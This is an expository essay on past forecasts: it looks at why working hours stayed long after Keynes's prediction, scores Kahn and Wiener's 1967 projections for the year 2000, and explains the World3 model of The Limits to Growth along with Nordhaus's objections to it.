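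High earners are harder for Friedman to explain. Their pay rose fastest, so on his account they should have cut their hours most. But Freeman reports that the American rich, who used to work shorter hours than the poor, came to work longer hours in the later twentieth century, as the "workaholic rich" replaced the idle rich. He thinks inequality lengthens hours because working late in the hope of promotion can bring a large financial reward where pay varies widely, but little where everyone earns much the same. This is a substitution effect, whereas Friedman argues that most families never experienced the income effect.

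Freeman notes in support that people work longer in the more unequal rich countries, and in American occupations with more unequal pay. These are correlations, and ambitious people may simply choose occupations with large rewards. But his account fits those at the top better than Friedman's does, while Friedman's may well be better for the typical worker, whose hourly pay stagnated.

### Saving for retirement

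Crafts proposed that longer retirements give people a reason to earn more before they retire, particularly if they are buying a house or building up a pension. He thought earlier writers had not stressed this explanation. A man of 65 could expect another 11.4 years of life in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so, other things being equal, he needs 1.6 times as much wealth at that age to keep up the same spending. Crafts gives the example of a worker who goes half-time at 55 and would otherwise have retired at 65 on two-thirds of his final salary. Going half-time costs him about 8.8 years' full pay in lost earnings and pension at 1931 life expectancy, and about 11 years' full pay at 2011 life expectancy.

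His figures also give a rough upper limit on this effect. Suppose a man of 20 wants to spend the same amount every year for the rest of his life, and earns no interest. In 1931 he would have had to save about 10 per cent of his earnings for retirement, and in 2011 about 28 per cent. If he met the whole difference by working longer rather than spending less, his hours would have risen by nearly a quarter. Without that increase, the British average for 2011 would have been about 1,320 hours instead of 1,641, which is still 540 more than Keynes's 780. Interest and state pensions would make the effect smaller.

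Longer retirement was partly a choice. Crafts attributes 8.8 of the additional 11.7 years of retirement that a young man could expect in 2011 to longer life. The rest came from men leaving work earlier, which is another way of taking free time. But contracts limited that choice. A 1994 survey found that 53 per cent of men faced an upper age limit in their jobs, and some might have preferred to work fewer hours for more years.

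### Labour institutions

Americans work much longer hours than Germans, although Bibow puts productivity in the leading western European countries at a level similar to that in the United States. People in both places can buy the same phones and cars, so new goods can't account for the difference. Freeman reported in 2008 that the average American adult worked 40 per cent more hours a year than the average European, partly because more Americans had jobs. He pointed to union policies and laws that limit hours in France and Germany, and to the larger rewards for long hours in the United States. Bibow adds that Americans often start their careers with student debt and have a thinner safety net.

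Institutions can also lengthen the working week. In 2006 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, which had led the campaign for shorter hours, agreed to extend Volkswagen's 29-hour week to 33 or 34 hours without extra pay. In return the company promised to keep production in Germany. Freeman saw this as a sign of competition from countries with lower wages.

But formal rules are only part of the explanation. Freeman notes that Americans typically had two weeks' holiday and left four days unused, while Europeans took almost all of their four or five weeks. Americans were also more likely to say they wanted longer hours at their current rate of pay. This could reflect a taste for work or goods, or equally insecurity and the hope of promotion.

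Comparisons between countries are the best evidence that something other than productivity and the supply of new goods strongly affects working hours. They don't show which institution matters most, because strong unions, generous welfare, high taxes and more equal pay tend to occur together. None of these arrangements has brought a large rich country near Keynes's figure. In 2024, Americans worked very roughly 465 hours a year more than Germans, who still worked some 550 hours more than Keynes had forecast.

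I would therefore give most weight to Boppart and Krusell's finding that hours respond only slightly to income across many countries, and I think institutions and unequal gains explain much of the variation around that pattern. It is still unclear why the response is so small. Status, habit, the taste for quality and more enjoyable work would each produce it, and telling them apart would take other evidence, such as how much pay people would give up for a better job or a shorter week.

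### Later forecasts of a leisure society

Many other writers made Keynes's mistake. In *The Elusive Leisure Society*, Veal (2009) traced almost a century of writing on the idea that leisure would replace work at the centre of life. Almost all the writers he covered expected working hours, or the demand for labour, to keep falling. In 1932 the American writer C. C. Furnas discussed a two-hour working day. Russell Lynes wrote in 1958 that the four-day week was on the "immediate horizon", and Kahn and Wiener forecast a leisure-oriented society in 1967.

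Many of these writers feared that people brought up to work would not know what to do with so much free time. George Cutten called his 1926 book *The Threat of Leisure*, and Henry Durant called his 1938 book *The Problem of Leisure*. Keynes himself wrote of the coming adjustment "with dread". Before them, Alfred Marshall, who had taught Keynes, argued in early editions of his *Principles of Economics* (1890) that adults with settled habits would not adapt quickly to long hours of leisure, and that raising the incomes of the poor would be better than suddenly cutting working hours.

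Unemployment gave the subject much of its urgency. Veal found that discussion grew in the 1930s, when many people blamed machines for the lack of jobs, and revived in the 1980s and 1990s as unemployment returned. During the prosperous 1950s and 1960s, writers could point to several decades of falling hours. Both groups were projecting the conditions of their own time, without a good reason to expect hours to keep falling until people lived a life of leisure.

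Some writers doubted that a leisure society was coming. David Dempsey wrote of the "myth" of a new leisure class in 1958, and Gilbert Burck published *Less Leisure than you Think* in 1970. Later critics have tended to forget these doubters and to make the optimists sound more confident than they were. Veal checked the writers whom recent scholars name as prophets of the leisure society, including the sociologists Daniel Bell and Alain Touraine, and found that several had not predicted one. He also traced an often-repeated 1960s estimate, that Americans could soon have a twenty-hour week or retire at 38, to a *Time* magazine article about testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 1967, but he could not find the testimony. Even as quoted, it was an estimate of what Americans could choose if they took their productivity gains as free time, not a forecast that they would.

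## What did Kahn and Wiener forecast for the year 2000, and how much of it happened?

The leisure-oriented society was only one of the possibilities that Kahn and Wiener described in 1967. Their book drew together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found in 1961 after becoming known as a nuclear strategist. The Commission on the Year 2000 had asked him for a set of likely developments to use as a starting point, and the essay in *Daedalus* summarizes the result. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes Kahn's biographer, who considered the book the most important single work in its field.

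### How they built the projection

Kahn and Wiener began with what they called the *multifold trend*, a set of thirteen developments in Western society, most of which went back centuries. Several were measurable, such as the growth of population, literacy, wealth and the share of people in cities, and the shrinking share of people in farming, fishing and mining. Others were the growth of scientific knowledge, organised research, worldwide industrialisation, and the rise of middle-class, bureaucratic and "meritocratic" elites. Culture was also becoming more worldly and empirical, or "Sensate", a term they took from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin. The list ended with a growing capacity for mass destruction, a faster pace of change, and the spread of all these trends around the world. They thought all thirteen were very likely to continue until 2000, though some might level off after that.

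Kahn and Wiener then looked back over the century in blocks of thirty-three years and asked what a surprise-free projection might have looked like in 1900 or 1933. In 1900, parliamentary government, Christianity and Western dominance seemed secure. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Soviet Union, fascism and the Depression. They conceded that probably no person or research group at either date would have predicted most of what followed. They were more hopeful about their own period, because governments seemed to have learned to keep their economies stable and growing.

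Next they projected measurable quantities, such as population and gross national product (GNP, which is close to GDP). They extended each curve and adjusted it for the theory and evidence that shaped expectations at the time. The result was the surprise-free projection, which they did not claim was likely. They wrote in the book that, out of a thousand possible futures, it might have a probability far below 1 per cent and still be more probable than any of the other 999.

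From this projection they built the Standard World and its eight "canonical variations". Two describe a more integrated world, in which governments consult one another and control their arms. Three describe a world that is almost as peaceful and prosperous but more inward-looking, with little coordination. The other three describe a troubled and violent world, though without a large war between the main powers. Within these groups the variations differ in, for example, whether communism is gaining or losing strength, or whether Europe or Japan has become especially dynamic.

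The eight variations cover a narrow range of possibilities. In all of them, Kahn and Wiener assumed that the ten major powers would develop more or less as in the surprise-free projection, and that the borders of established countries would hardly change. The variations differ in political climate, but none describes a world in which one of the ten powers has ceased to exist.

Kahn and Wiener denied in the book that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions. He applies the denial to the large scenarios and scores the specific statements. This approach seems right, since Kahn and Wiener described their numerical ranges as bets they would be willing to make. They would also have bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would contain fewer big surprises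 than either of the first two. They didn't define a big surprise, but the period had no world war, so they might well have won.

### Population and output

The table compares their main figures for 2000 with what happened. The outcomes are rounded.

| | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Outcome in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (millions) | 6,400 | 6,150 | +4% |
| United States | 320 | 282 | +13% |
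| Japan | 120 | 127 | −6% |
| Soviet Union | 350 | 288, in fifteen countries | +22% |
| China | 1,300 | 1,263 | +3% |
| India | 1,000 | 1,060 | −6% |
| Nigeria | 150 | 123 | +22% |
| US output per head (1965 dollars) | under 5,000 to over 15,000 | 7,700–8,250 | inside the range |

Kahn and Wiener forecast the world's total population well, with an error about a quarter as large as that of their own "naïve" projection. This was partly because their errors for individual countries cancelled out. They overestimated the United States, the Soviet Union and Nigeria by a combined total of about 130 million people, and underestimated India, Japan and Pakistan by about 120 million, counting Bangladesh, which was part of Pakistan until 1971. They overestimated American population growth by more than 40%, expecting an increase of 125 million from the 1965 population of 195 million, when the actual increase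 was 87 million.

This kind of projection works well for large totals that change slowly. At one of the commission's meetings, the oceanographer Roger Revelle extended a statistical trend to predict that the air would hold about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900. The measured increase was almost exactly that.

The official price index for American GDP rose about 4.4-fold between 1965 and 2000, so American output per head of $36,300 in 2000 comes to about $8,250 in 1965 dollars. But statisticians have since revised the 1965 accounts upwards, so it is fairer to compare growth. Real output per head grew about 2.17-fold, which would have raised Kahn and Wiener's 1965 figure of $3,560 to about $7,700.

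Both figures fall inside Kahn and Wiener's range, but it was wide enough to allow for anything from 1 to more than 4 per cent growth a year. Their best estimate was much too high. It put total GNP close to the top of a range that ran from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion, whereas the actual figure was around $2,200 billion. If "close to the top" means at least $3,200 billion, it comes to $10,000 or more for each of the 320 million people they expected. Assuming growth of 2 per cent a year, roughly the American average over the previous century, would have given a much closer estimate of about $7,100 per person.

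Kahn and Wiener did better on which economies would be largest, but only as well as a forecaster who assumed no change from 1965. Eight of the ten major powers in their projection were the eight largest economies in 2000 at market exchange rates. India was about thirteenth, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The same ten countries had been the largest economies in 1965.

Their classification of countries by income is a more demanding test. They defined five classes in 1965 dollars, from pre-industrial ($50 to $200 a head) to post-industrial (above roughly $4,000), and called their chart "rather impressionistic". One success was placing South Korea and Taiwan, both still poor in 1967, in the fourth class, mass consumption, which began at about $1,500. South Korea reached about $2,800 by 2000.

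Kahn and Wiener's worst miss was the Soviet Union, which they expected to be in the early stages of post-industrial society by 2000. Russia's output that year was about $400 a head in 1965 dollars. Adjusted for lower Russian prices, it was about $1,550, hardly more than the $1,500 they gave for the Soviet Union at the time they wrote.

Kahn and Wiener also expected more than 90 per cent of the world's people to live in countries that had left the pre-industrial range. At market exchange rates this was wrong, because India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria, with nearly a quarter of the world's population, were still below the range's upper limit of $200. All four exceed that limit if we adjust for their lower prices, so whether the forecast was right depends on the measure used, which Kahn and Wiener did not specify in their essay.

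### Kahn's forecasts for Japan

Japan's income per head was still below $1,000 in 1967, but Kahn and Wiener expected a "second rise" of Japan and placed it among the clearly post-industrial countries of 2000. Kahn had gone further by November 1970, when he published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* and NZPA-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power* reported his view that the country might well become the world's leading economic power by late in the century or early in the next. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) did not believe that Japan would overtake the United States in total output, but they thought it likely to have the higher GNP per head by 1985.

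Japanese output per head, adjusted for differences in prices, rose from 35 per cent of the American level in 1960 to 40 per cent in 1962, according to Public Purpose's *14 Nations*. If both countries had kept growing at that pace, Japan would have caught up in about 1977. Two good years are a poor basis for a trend, but 1985 looks like a moderate guess by comparison.

In 1985 Japanese output per head was a little under two-thirds of the American figure at market exchange rates. The yen then rose steeply, and on that measure Japan moved ahead in 1987 and was still ahead in 2000. Adjusted for prices, Japanese output per head never caught up, and in 2000 it was about three-quarters of the American level. Japan's total output that year was about half that of the United States. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 and Germany's did so in 2023, so the version of the forecast dated "early in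 the next" century has failed too.

Kahn was right that Japan would join the richest countries, which many people doubted in the 1960s. But he wrongly expected it to keep gaining after it had caught up. A country that is behind can grow quickly by adopting methods others have already developed, and this advantage shrinks as it catches up.

### Work, leisure and giant cities

Kahn and Wiener correctly expected most people in a post-industrial society to work in services. But about three-fifths of American workers already did so in 1967, so for the United States the forecast mostly described the present. By 2000 the share was about four-fifths. They also distinguished service jobs that support farming and industry from *quaternary* jobs, which serve other services or one another. Because quaternary jobs were concentrated in government, the professions and non-profit organisations, Kahn and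 Wiener inferred that private companies would no longer be the main source of innovation.

American companies paid for about a third of the country's research and development in the mid-1960s and more than two-thirds in 2000, the opposite of the change Kahn and Wiener forecast. They were writing when the federal government was spending heavily on space and defence, and they mistook its leading role for part of a long-term shift.

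Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of working hours show the same contrast between trend and theory as Keynes's. According to Veal, they put full-time work at about 2,000 hours a year and calculated that post-war trends would reduce this to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. They then set the trend aside, thinking it probable that people would again take more of their productivity gains as leisure. In that case, they could imagine hours falling well below 1,500, or even below 1,000. Veal found no stated basis for this. In their leisure-oriented scenario, people worked 1,100 hours a year over 147 days.

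The average American worker worked about 1,850 hours in 2000, within the range Kahn and Wiener had calculated from the trend. That average includes part-time workers, so full-time workers' hours had fallen even less.

Veal suggests that slow productivity growth may explain the miss. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed 3 per cent a year, which he says would have raised output by 150 per cent with constant hours, but the actual rise was only about 85 per cent. The hours elasticity of about −0.2 from Boppart and Krusell's long-run figures makes it possible to check how much difference this made:

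With the expected growth: 2,000 × 2.5^(−0.2) ≈ 1,665 hours

With the actual growth: 2,000 × 1.85^(−0.2) ≈ 1,770 hours

The slowdown therefore accounts for about 100 hours, less than a third of the gap between the outcome and 1,500. Most of the error came from expecting people to want much more leisure as they grew richer.

Kahn and Wiener also expected people to care less about work, achievement and getting ahead. According to *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação* (Andrioni, 2019), a study of the book's post-industrial society, about half of workers would keep normal hours, a fifth of people would work longer, and another 20 to 30 per cent would work only now and then, to pay for their leisure. Some would detest work or see it as an interruption, while others would still treat it as a mission. The share of American adults with a job or looking for one reached a record of about 67 per cent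 in 2000, largely because more women had taken paid work. This is only indirect evidence about values, since people can value work less and still do it, but it does rule out the pattern of employment that Kahn and Wiener derived from those values.

Kahn and Wiener were more accurate about automation. By Andrioni's account, they thought that machines might eliminate about two million American jobs a year, but that a growing economy would create new ones if governments managed it properly. The number of employed Americans rose from about 74 million in 1967 to 137 million in 2000. They also considered whether computers might equal or surpass human intelligence and creativity, but thought it more likely that in this period computers would become an important tool at home and in public life.

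Their most memorable social forecast was of three enormous urban regions. "Boswash" would run from Boston to Washington, "Chipitts" from Chicago to Pittsburgh, and "Sansan" from Santa Barbara, or even San Francisco, to San Diego.

| | Forecast for 2000 | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boswash | just under 80 million | 45–50 million |
| Chipitts | 40 million or more | 23 million in the cities they named |
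| Sansan | 20 million or more | 20 million from Santa Barbara to San Diego |

The regions' boundaries are loose, and a wider boundary for Chipitts would add several million people, but only the Californian figure was close. Kahn and Wiener wrote that the three regions would contain about half of all Americans, although their own figures add up to 44 per cent. The actual share was around a third. They extrapolated the growth of the old industrial cities, but many Americans moved to places such as Texas, Florida and Arizona. They also overestimated urbanisation. They expected 80 to 90 per cent of people in developed countries to live in urban areas by 2000, and the actual figure was about 74 per cent.

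### What the surprise-free rule left out

The rule required Kahn and Wiener to set aside dramatic events. The main ones they listed in Daedalus included war, revolution, famine, depression, a revival of fascism, new mass religions, very cheap weapons of mass destruction, and an economically dynamic China growing at 10 per cent a year.

Kahn and Wiener noticed that Chinese communities did well almost everywhere outside China, and that their economies could sustain growth of about 8 per cent a year. They nevertheless thought it unlikely, or at best an open question, that China would regain its former standing in the world. China itself later grew at a similar rate. The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race*, using World Bank data published in 2002, put its trend growth since 1980 at nearly 10 per cent a year, although some estimates are closer to 8.

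Leaving out this possibility made Kahn and Wiener's projection for 2000 only slightly less accurate, because China started from so low a level that it was still just the sixth-largest economy after two decades of rapid growth. At about $220 a head in 1965 dollars, it had just entered the partly industrialised class they had assigned it to. The omission would have mattered far more in a projection for 2010 or 2020. They did briefly mention China among several countries that might become great powers in the first third of the twenty-first century.

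Kahn and Wiener did not list the collapse of the Soviet Union among the surprises they excluded, though their general exclusion of revolution may cover it. They assumed its survival in the Standard World and every variation, and expected East Germany to become a power of intermediate rank. In 1974, Kahn and Martel gave German reunification a "very low" probability and saw almost all European borders as generally accepted, except those of East Germany.

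Yet a footnote by Kahn and Martel contained part of the explanation for the later Soviet collapse. They argued that the Soviet Union needed a secret police to hold Ukraine and the rest of the old Russian empire together, and so could never do it under parliamentary government. When Mikhail Gorbachev loosened political control in the late 1980s, the republics broke away within a few years. A scenario that worked out the consequences of Kahn and Martel's argument would have been more useful than another one that varied the strength of communism.

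Other forecasters still made the same assumption in 1989. That May, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, The Christian Science Monitor's *World Power Center Shifts Toward Pacific Rim, Study Says* reported on a RAND study of the next twenty years, prepared for the Department of Defense. The study assumed the "continued adversarial posture of the Soviet Union."

In *Can Washington Successfully Prepare for the Future?* (2018), RAND reviewed three periods of its own choosing: 1910–1935, 1950–1975 and 1990–2015. Life expectancy, world output and urbanisation rose in all three, but sudden breaks did more to define each period. Kahn and Wiener had found much the same when they looked back from 1967. A surprise-free projection can therefore be fairly accurate about the quantities it projects and still give a poor picture of the period, because it leaves out sudden breaks.

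### The hundred innovations

The book's technology forecasts are the easiest to score, because Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations for the last third of the century. Most people would call the first twenty-five progress, such as better weather forecasts. The next twenty-five were more controversial, including new techniques for surveillance and for choosing the sex of unborn children. They added the other fifty partly because they found them interesting and partly to show how easy it was to produce such a list.

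Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each item independently. The possible ratings were 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay", a good one that had come true), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the items met this standard.

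The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation (listed separately for short and long periods), nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Muehlhauser notes that the judges agreed most on clear items, like satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

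The averaging makes the test somewhat strict. If five judges gave an item a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average would be about 2.4 and the item would fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. But vague wording helped Kahn and Wiener. For example, some new technique for keeping fit was very likely to appear within thirty-three years. It is unclear which effect was larger.

Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no other field, from health and materials to defence and aerospace, did better than 50 per cent. If computers and communication made up, say, eighteen of the hundred items, then about 37 per cent of the remaining items were correct.

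Albright asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had made this field more predictable than others. This is plausible, because when the cost of computing falls steadily for decades, a forecaster can predict new uses by working out what people would do with cheaper machines. Kahn and Wiener foresaw two-way pocket phones, real-time banking and home access to shared computers. Nothing comparable drove down the cost of hibernation or tunnelling. But this explanation came after the results, and anyone using it in 1967 would have had to know that a trend Gordon Moore had described only two years earlier would last.

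Several of the forecasts that had failed by 2000 have since come true. Reusable boosters for cheaper space launches became routine in the 2010s, and effective drugs for appetite and weight control came into wide use in the 2020s. Kahn and Wiener also expected computers to assist with translation, teaching and medical diagnosis, and to serve to some degree as a "general intellectual collaborator". That description would have been generous for any computer in 2000, but it fits AI systems that more than a billion people now use. A panel that repeated Albright's exercise today would give a higher score, which suggests that Kahn and Wiener were better at identifying possible technologies than at predicting when they would arrive. Their forecasts were for the year 2000, however, so 45 per cent remains the score for what they predicted.

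### Were they overconfident?

Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends on how hard the forecasts were and how sure Kahn and Wiener were of them. Nobody polled other experts on the same hundred items in 1967, so there is no baseline for measuring skill. Calibration is easier to judge because Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

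Muehlhauser suggests that Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, in which case they were overconfident by at least 45 percentage points. Ordinary people in experiments are overconfident by far less. When they claim to be 90 per cent sure of their answers to hard general-knowledge questions, they are right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On Muehlhauser's milder reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might mean a probability of 65 to 90 per cent each.

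The milder reading reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The panel found about 45 successes. Ninety items with a 65 per cent chance each should produce about 59, even if every other item on the list fails. At the upper end, 95 items with a 90 per cent chance each should produce about 86.

Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of twenty-five "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that if the second list was less likely than the first, Kahn and Wiener must have given every item on the first a probability above 83 per cent.

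That inference is a little too strong. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that the second list was less likely as a group, in which case the two ranges could overlap. But their essay in Daedalus supports his conclusion, because it introduced the hundred as areas in which innovation would "almost certainly" occur. That is hard to reconcile with a probability of 65 per cent. Innovation *in an area* is a weaker claim than success, which could justify "almost certainly" for "new techniques in adult education", but hardly for "programmed dreams" or an inexpensive missile defence.

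Other statements in the book also suggest that Kahn and Wiener were too confident. They suspected that construction of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, would start in the mid-1970s, and that countries would build them widely in the 1980s and 1990s. Only a handful of large ones ever operated. A panel could test Kahn and Wiener's judgement further by rating the twenty-five less likely possibilities in the same way as the hundred. If the less likely ones came true nearly as often, Kahn and Wiener were also unable to tell their safer forecasts from their riskier ones.

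## How does the Limits to Growth model work, and what did it project?

*The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to explore what happens when population, industry, food, resources and pollution all affect one another, whereas Kahn and Wiener mostly extended trends one at a time.

The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting in April 1968, when the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together thirty people from ten countries to discuss the world's long-term problems. In 1970 Jay Forrester of MIT showed the club a small global model, which he published a year later in *World Dynamics*. Dennis Meadows then led a team of seventeen that developed the model into World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation.

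### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of people or machines. A *flow* changes a stock over time, as births and deaths change the population. A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that leads back to where it started. For example, factories make machines, and some of those machines go into new factories that make still more. This is a positive loop, which produces exponential growth. In a negative loop, a change tends to cancel itself, as when having more machines means that more wear out each year.

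World3 has about 150 variables, according to Nordhaus's *Lethal Model 2* (1992), but a few links account for most of its behavior. Industrial capital produces goods, some of which become new industrial capital. Other goods are used for farming, as tractors and irrigation ditches, or for services, as schools and hospitals. More food and better health care lengthen people's lives. As industrial output per person rises, parents want fewer children, though this change may take a generation or two.

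Industry also uses up non-renewable resources. Use per person rises steeply as a country industrialises, then levels off at around seven times the 1970 world average if other countries follow the American pattern. As the remaining stock shrinks, extracting each tonne takes more capital. Industry and farming also release long-lasting pollutants, which later reduce harvests and shorten lives.

World3 has no separate countries, combines all non-renewable resources into one stock, and treats pollution as a single type. Some of the relationships between its variables are guesses. For example, Meadows and colleagues had very little data on how pollution affects lifespan, so they assumed that ten times the 1970 level would do almost no harm and a hundred times would do a great deal of harm. They kept this guess because other plausible curves led to the same general behaviour in the model.

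### The standard run

The central 1972 run, called the standard run, starts in 1900 and roughly follows history until 1970. About 95 per cent of the original resources remain in 1970, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Use then rises sharply as population and industry grow, and miners have to turn to poorer deposits.

An invented economy can illustrate why this stops growth. Suppose it has 100 units of capital, and obtaining resources ties up 5 of them. Each of the other 95 produces a third of a unit of goods a year, a quarter of those goods become new capital, and 5 units of capital wear out. Investment is

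95 × 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 7.9

so capital grows by 2.9 units a year. If obtaining resources ties up 40 units, investment drops to 5.0, which only replaces what wears out. At 60 units, investment is 3.3 and capital shrinks by 1.7 units a year. The economy can therefore start to contract while plenty of ore is still in the ground. Contraction brings little relief, because even a smaller economy keeps using up resources and extraction keeps getting harder.

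In the model, farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and energy, and hospitals depend on it for equipment, so food and health care decline with industrial output. Population keeps growing for a while, because many young people have not yet had children and parents are slow to change how many they want. It falls once hunger and poor health care push the death rate above the birth rate.

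On the printed curves, food and industrial output per person peak between about 2000 and 2015, and population peaks around 2030 or a little later. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) summarised the business-as-usual scenario as an end to rising welfare around 2020 and a collapse from about 2030. Three of the original authors published a revised version, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus reported that in its baseline run, food per person peaks in 1994, industrial output per person around 2010 and population around 2035. By 2100, population has fallen by more than half, and industrial output per person is about 5 per cent of its peak.

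### Why a larger stock adds so little time

Part of the case for limits is simple arithmetic. If people use one unit of a resource in the first year and their use grows at a rate r, the total they have used after t years is

(e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r

A stock that would last S years at constant use contains S units. It runs out when total use equals S, which happens after

t = ln(rS + 1) ÷ r

For a stock of 250 years and growth of 4 per cent a year, this gives

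ln(0.04 × 250 + 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 60 years

With twice the stock, it gives

ln(0.04 × 500 + 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 76 years

Doubling the stock adds only 16 years, because use is so high by the time the first 250 units are gone that the second 250 go very quickly. The original stock also runs out suddenly, with about 60 per cent left after forty years and none after sixty.

Meadows and colleagues applied the formula to the reserves known in 1970. Four of their nineteen resources show the range.

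| Resource | Years at constant use | Growth in use per year | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

The figures in the fourth column are projections that assume fixed reserves and steady growth in use. The book adds that actual availability will depend on ore grades, costs, new mining technology and substitutes. Critics have often treated the figures as forecasts. The economist Robert Stavins, for example, noted in his comment on Nordhaus's paper that gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should have run out by 1992.

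The team also built a model of chromium use that included those factors. In it, use first grows exponentially while better mining methods keep the price low. Then costs rise faster than technology can reduce them, and buyers economise or switch to other metals. Mining stops after 125 years, when other materials have replaced chromium in 60 per cent of its original uses and the last 5 per cent of the ore is too expensive to extract. Doubling the reserves in 1970 extends mining by 20 years.

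The formula is just as sensitive to lower growth rates. If use grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 4, the 250-year stock lasts 90 years. If use falls by 0.4 per cent a year, the stock never runs out, because total use approaches 250 units but never exceeds them. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether an economy has to use more resources every year to grow.

### Runs with better technology

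The team next tested whether larger stocks or better technology would prevent the collapse. The improvements in the table begin in 1975, except for the larger stock of resources.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
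| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution at once, before 2100 |

Each improvement removes one limit, and the economy then grows until it reaches another. Each improvement also happens only once. If industry cuts its pollution per unit of output to a quarter, total pollution returns to its old level once output quadruples, which takes about 35 years at 4 per cent growth. Perfect birth control does not stop population growth either, because in the model many parents still want large families.

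Delays then cause growth to overshoot the limit. Meadows and colleagues noted that some carcinogens take as long as twenty years to produce symptoms. If emissions grow by 4 per cent a year, they will have more than doubled by the time doctors notice the harm, and much of the later damage will already be unavoidable. The same delay would do little harm if emissions were constant. A fast-growing society therefore needs to act well before it sees a problem, but the people in these runs react only afterwards.

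### Runs with stabilising policies

The team found that deliberately limiting growth could prevent collapse in the model. Holding population constant was not enough, because industrial capital kept growing and used up the resources. When the team also held capital constant, resources still ran down too quickly. The stable runs combined limits on both with recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting equipment, and a shift in spending from goods to food and services. When the team delayed these policies until 2000, food and resources ran short before 2100.

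The 2004 version of the model gave a somewhat more hopeful result for technology. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a run with unprecedented innovation avoids outright collapse with little change in society's priorities. Welfare still declines for a time, because the new technologies are so expensive that too little is left for farming, health and education. Welfare is highest in the stabilised run, in which people choose services over more goods.

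### What the modellers said they were predicting

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their work was prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word". They wanted to know which *behaviour mode* was most likely, that is, whether population and industry would level off smoothly, oscillate, or overshoot and collapse. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the time axis vague to discourage readers from looking up values for particular years. They also did not expect events after the peak to resemble the graphs, because people would surely change their behaviour once incomes and population began to fall.

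The individual runs are therefore best treated as projections. But *The Limits to Growth* also made a stronger claim, that without major change in the present system growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a conditional long-range forecast with a deadline of about 2072. The authors were confident because they had tried to choose optimistic values wherever they were unsure, and because they believed the feedback loops mattered more than the exact numbers. They thought a wrong number could change the date of a collapse but not whether one happened.

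### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus first attacked this kind of model in a 1973 paper, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". His target was Forrester's smaller model, but Bardi argues in a 2011 book on the controversy that the criticism clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not based his equations on data and had left out technical progress, substitution and prices. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misused the data. They said he had compared the effect of living standards on population, which the model isolates from other factors, with data from real countries, where food, crowding and pollution also differ.

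That reply answers only the complaint about population. Technical progress was the more important issue, and Nordhaus returned to it in 1992 with a much simpler model. Labour contributes 60 per cent of output, capital 20 per cent, and land and natural resources 10 per cent each. The amount of land is fixed, capital grows in line with output, population grows at a rate n, and resource use falls at a rate μ as the stock runs down. If technical progress raises the productivity of all inputs together by h a year, then

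growth of output per person = (h − 0.2 × n − 0.1 × μ) ÷ 0.8

He set n at 1 per cent and μ at 0.5 per cent. Without technical progress, output per person falls by about 0.3 per cent a year, so living standards decline indefinitely. Progress of 0.25 per cent a year is enough to prevent this, and the historical rate in developed countries was 1 to 2 per cent. With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, output per person grows by about 0.9 per cent a year.

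A small change in h turns endless decline into endless growth, which is a serious problem for the claim that the numbers hardly matter. This result also explains why the 1972 technology runs failed. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any single improvement, however large, but it may not overtake one that continues every year.

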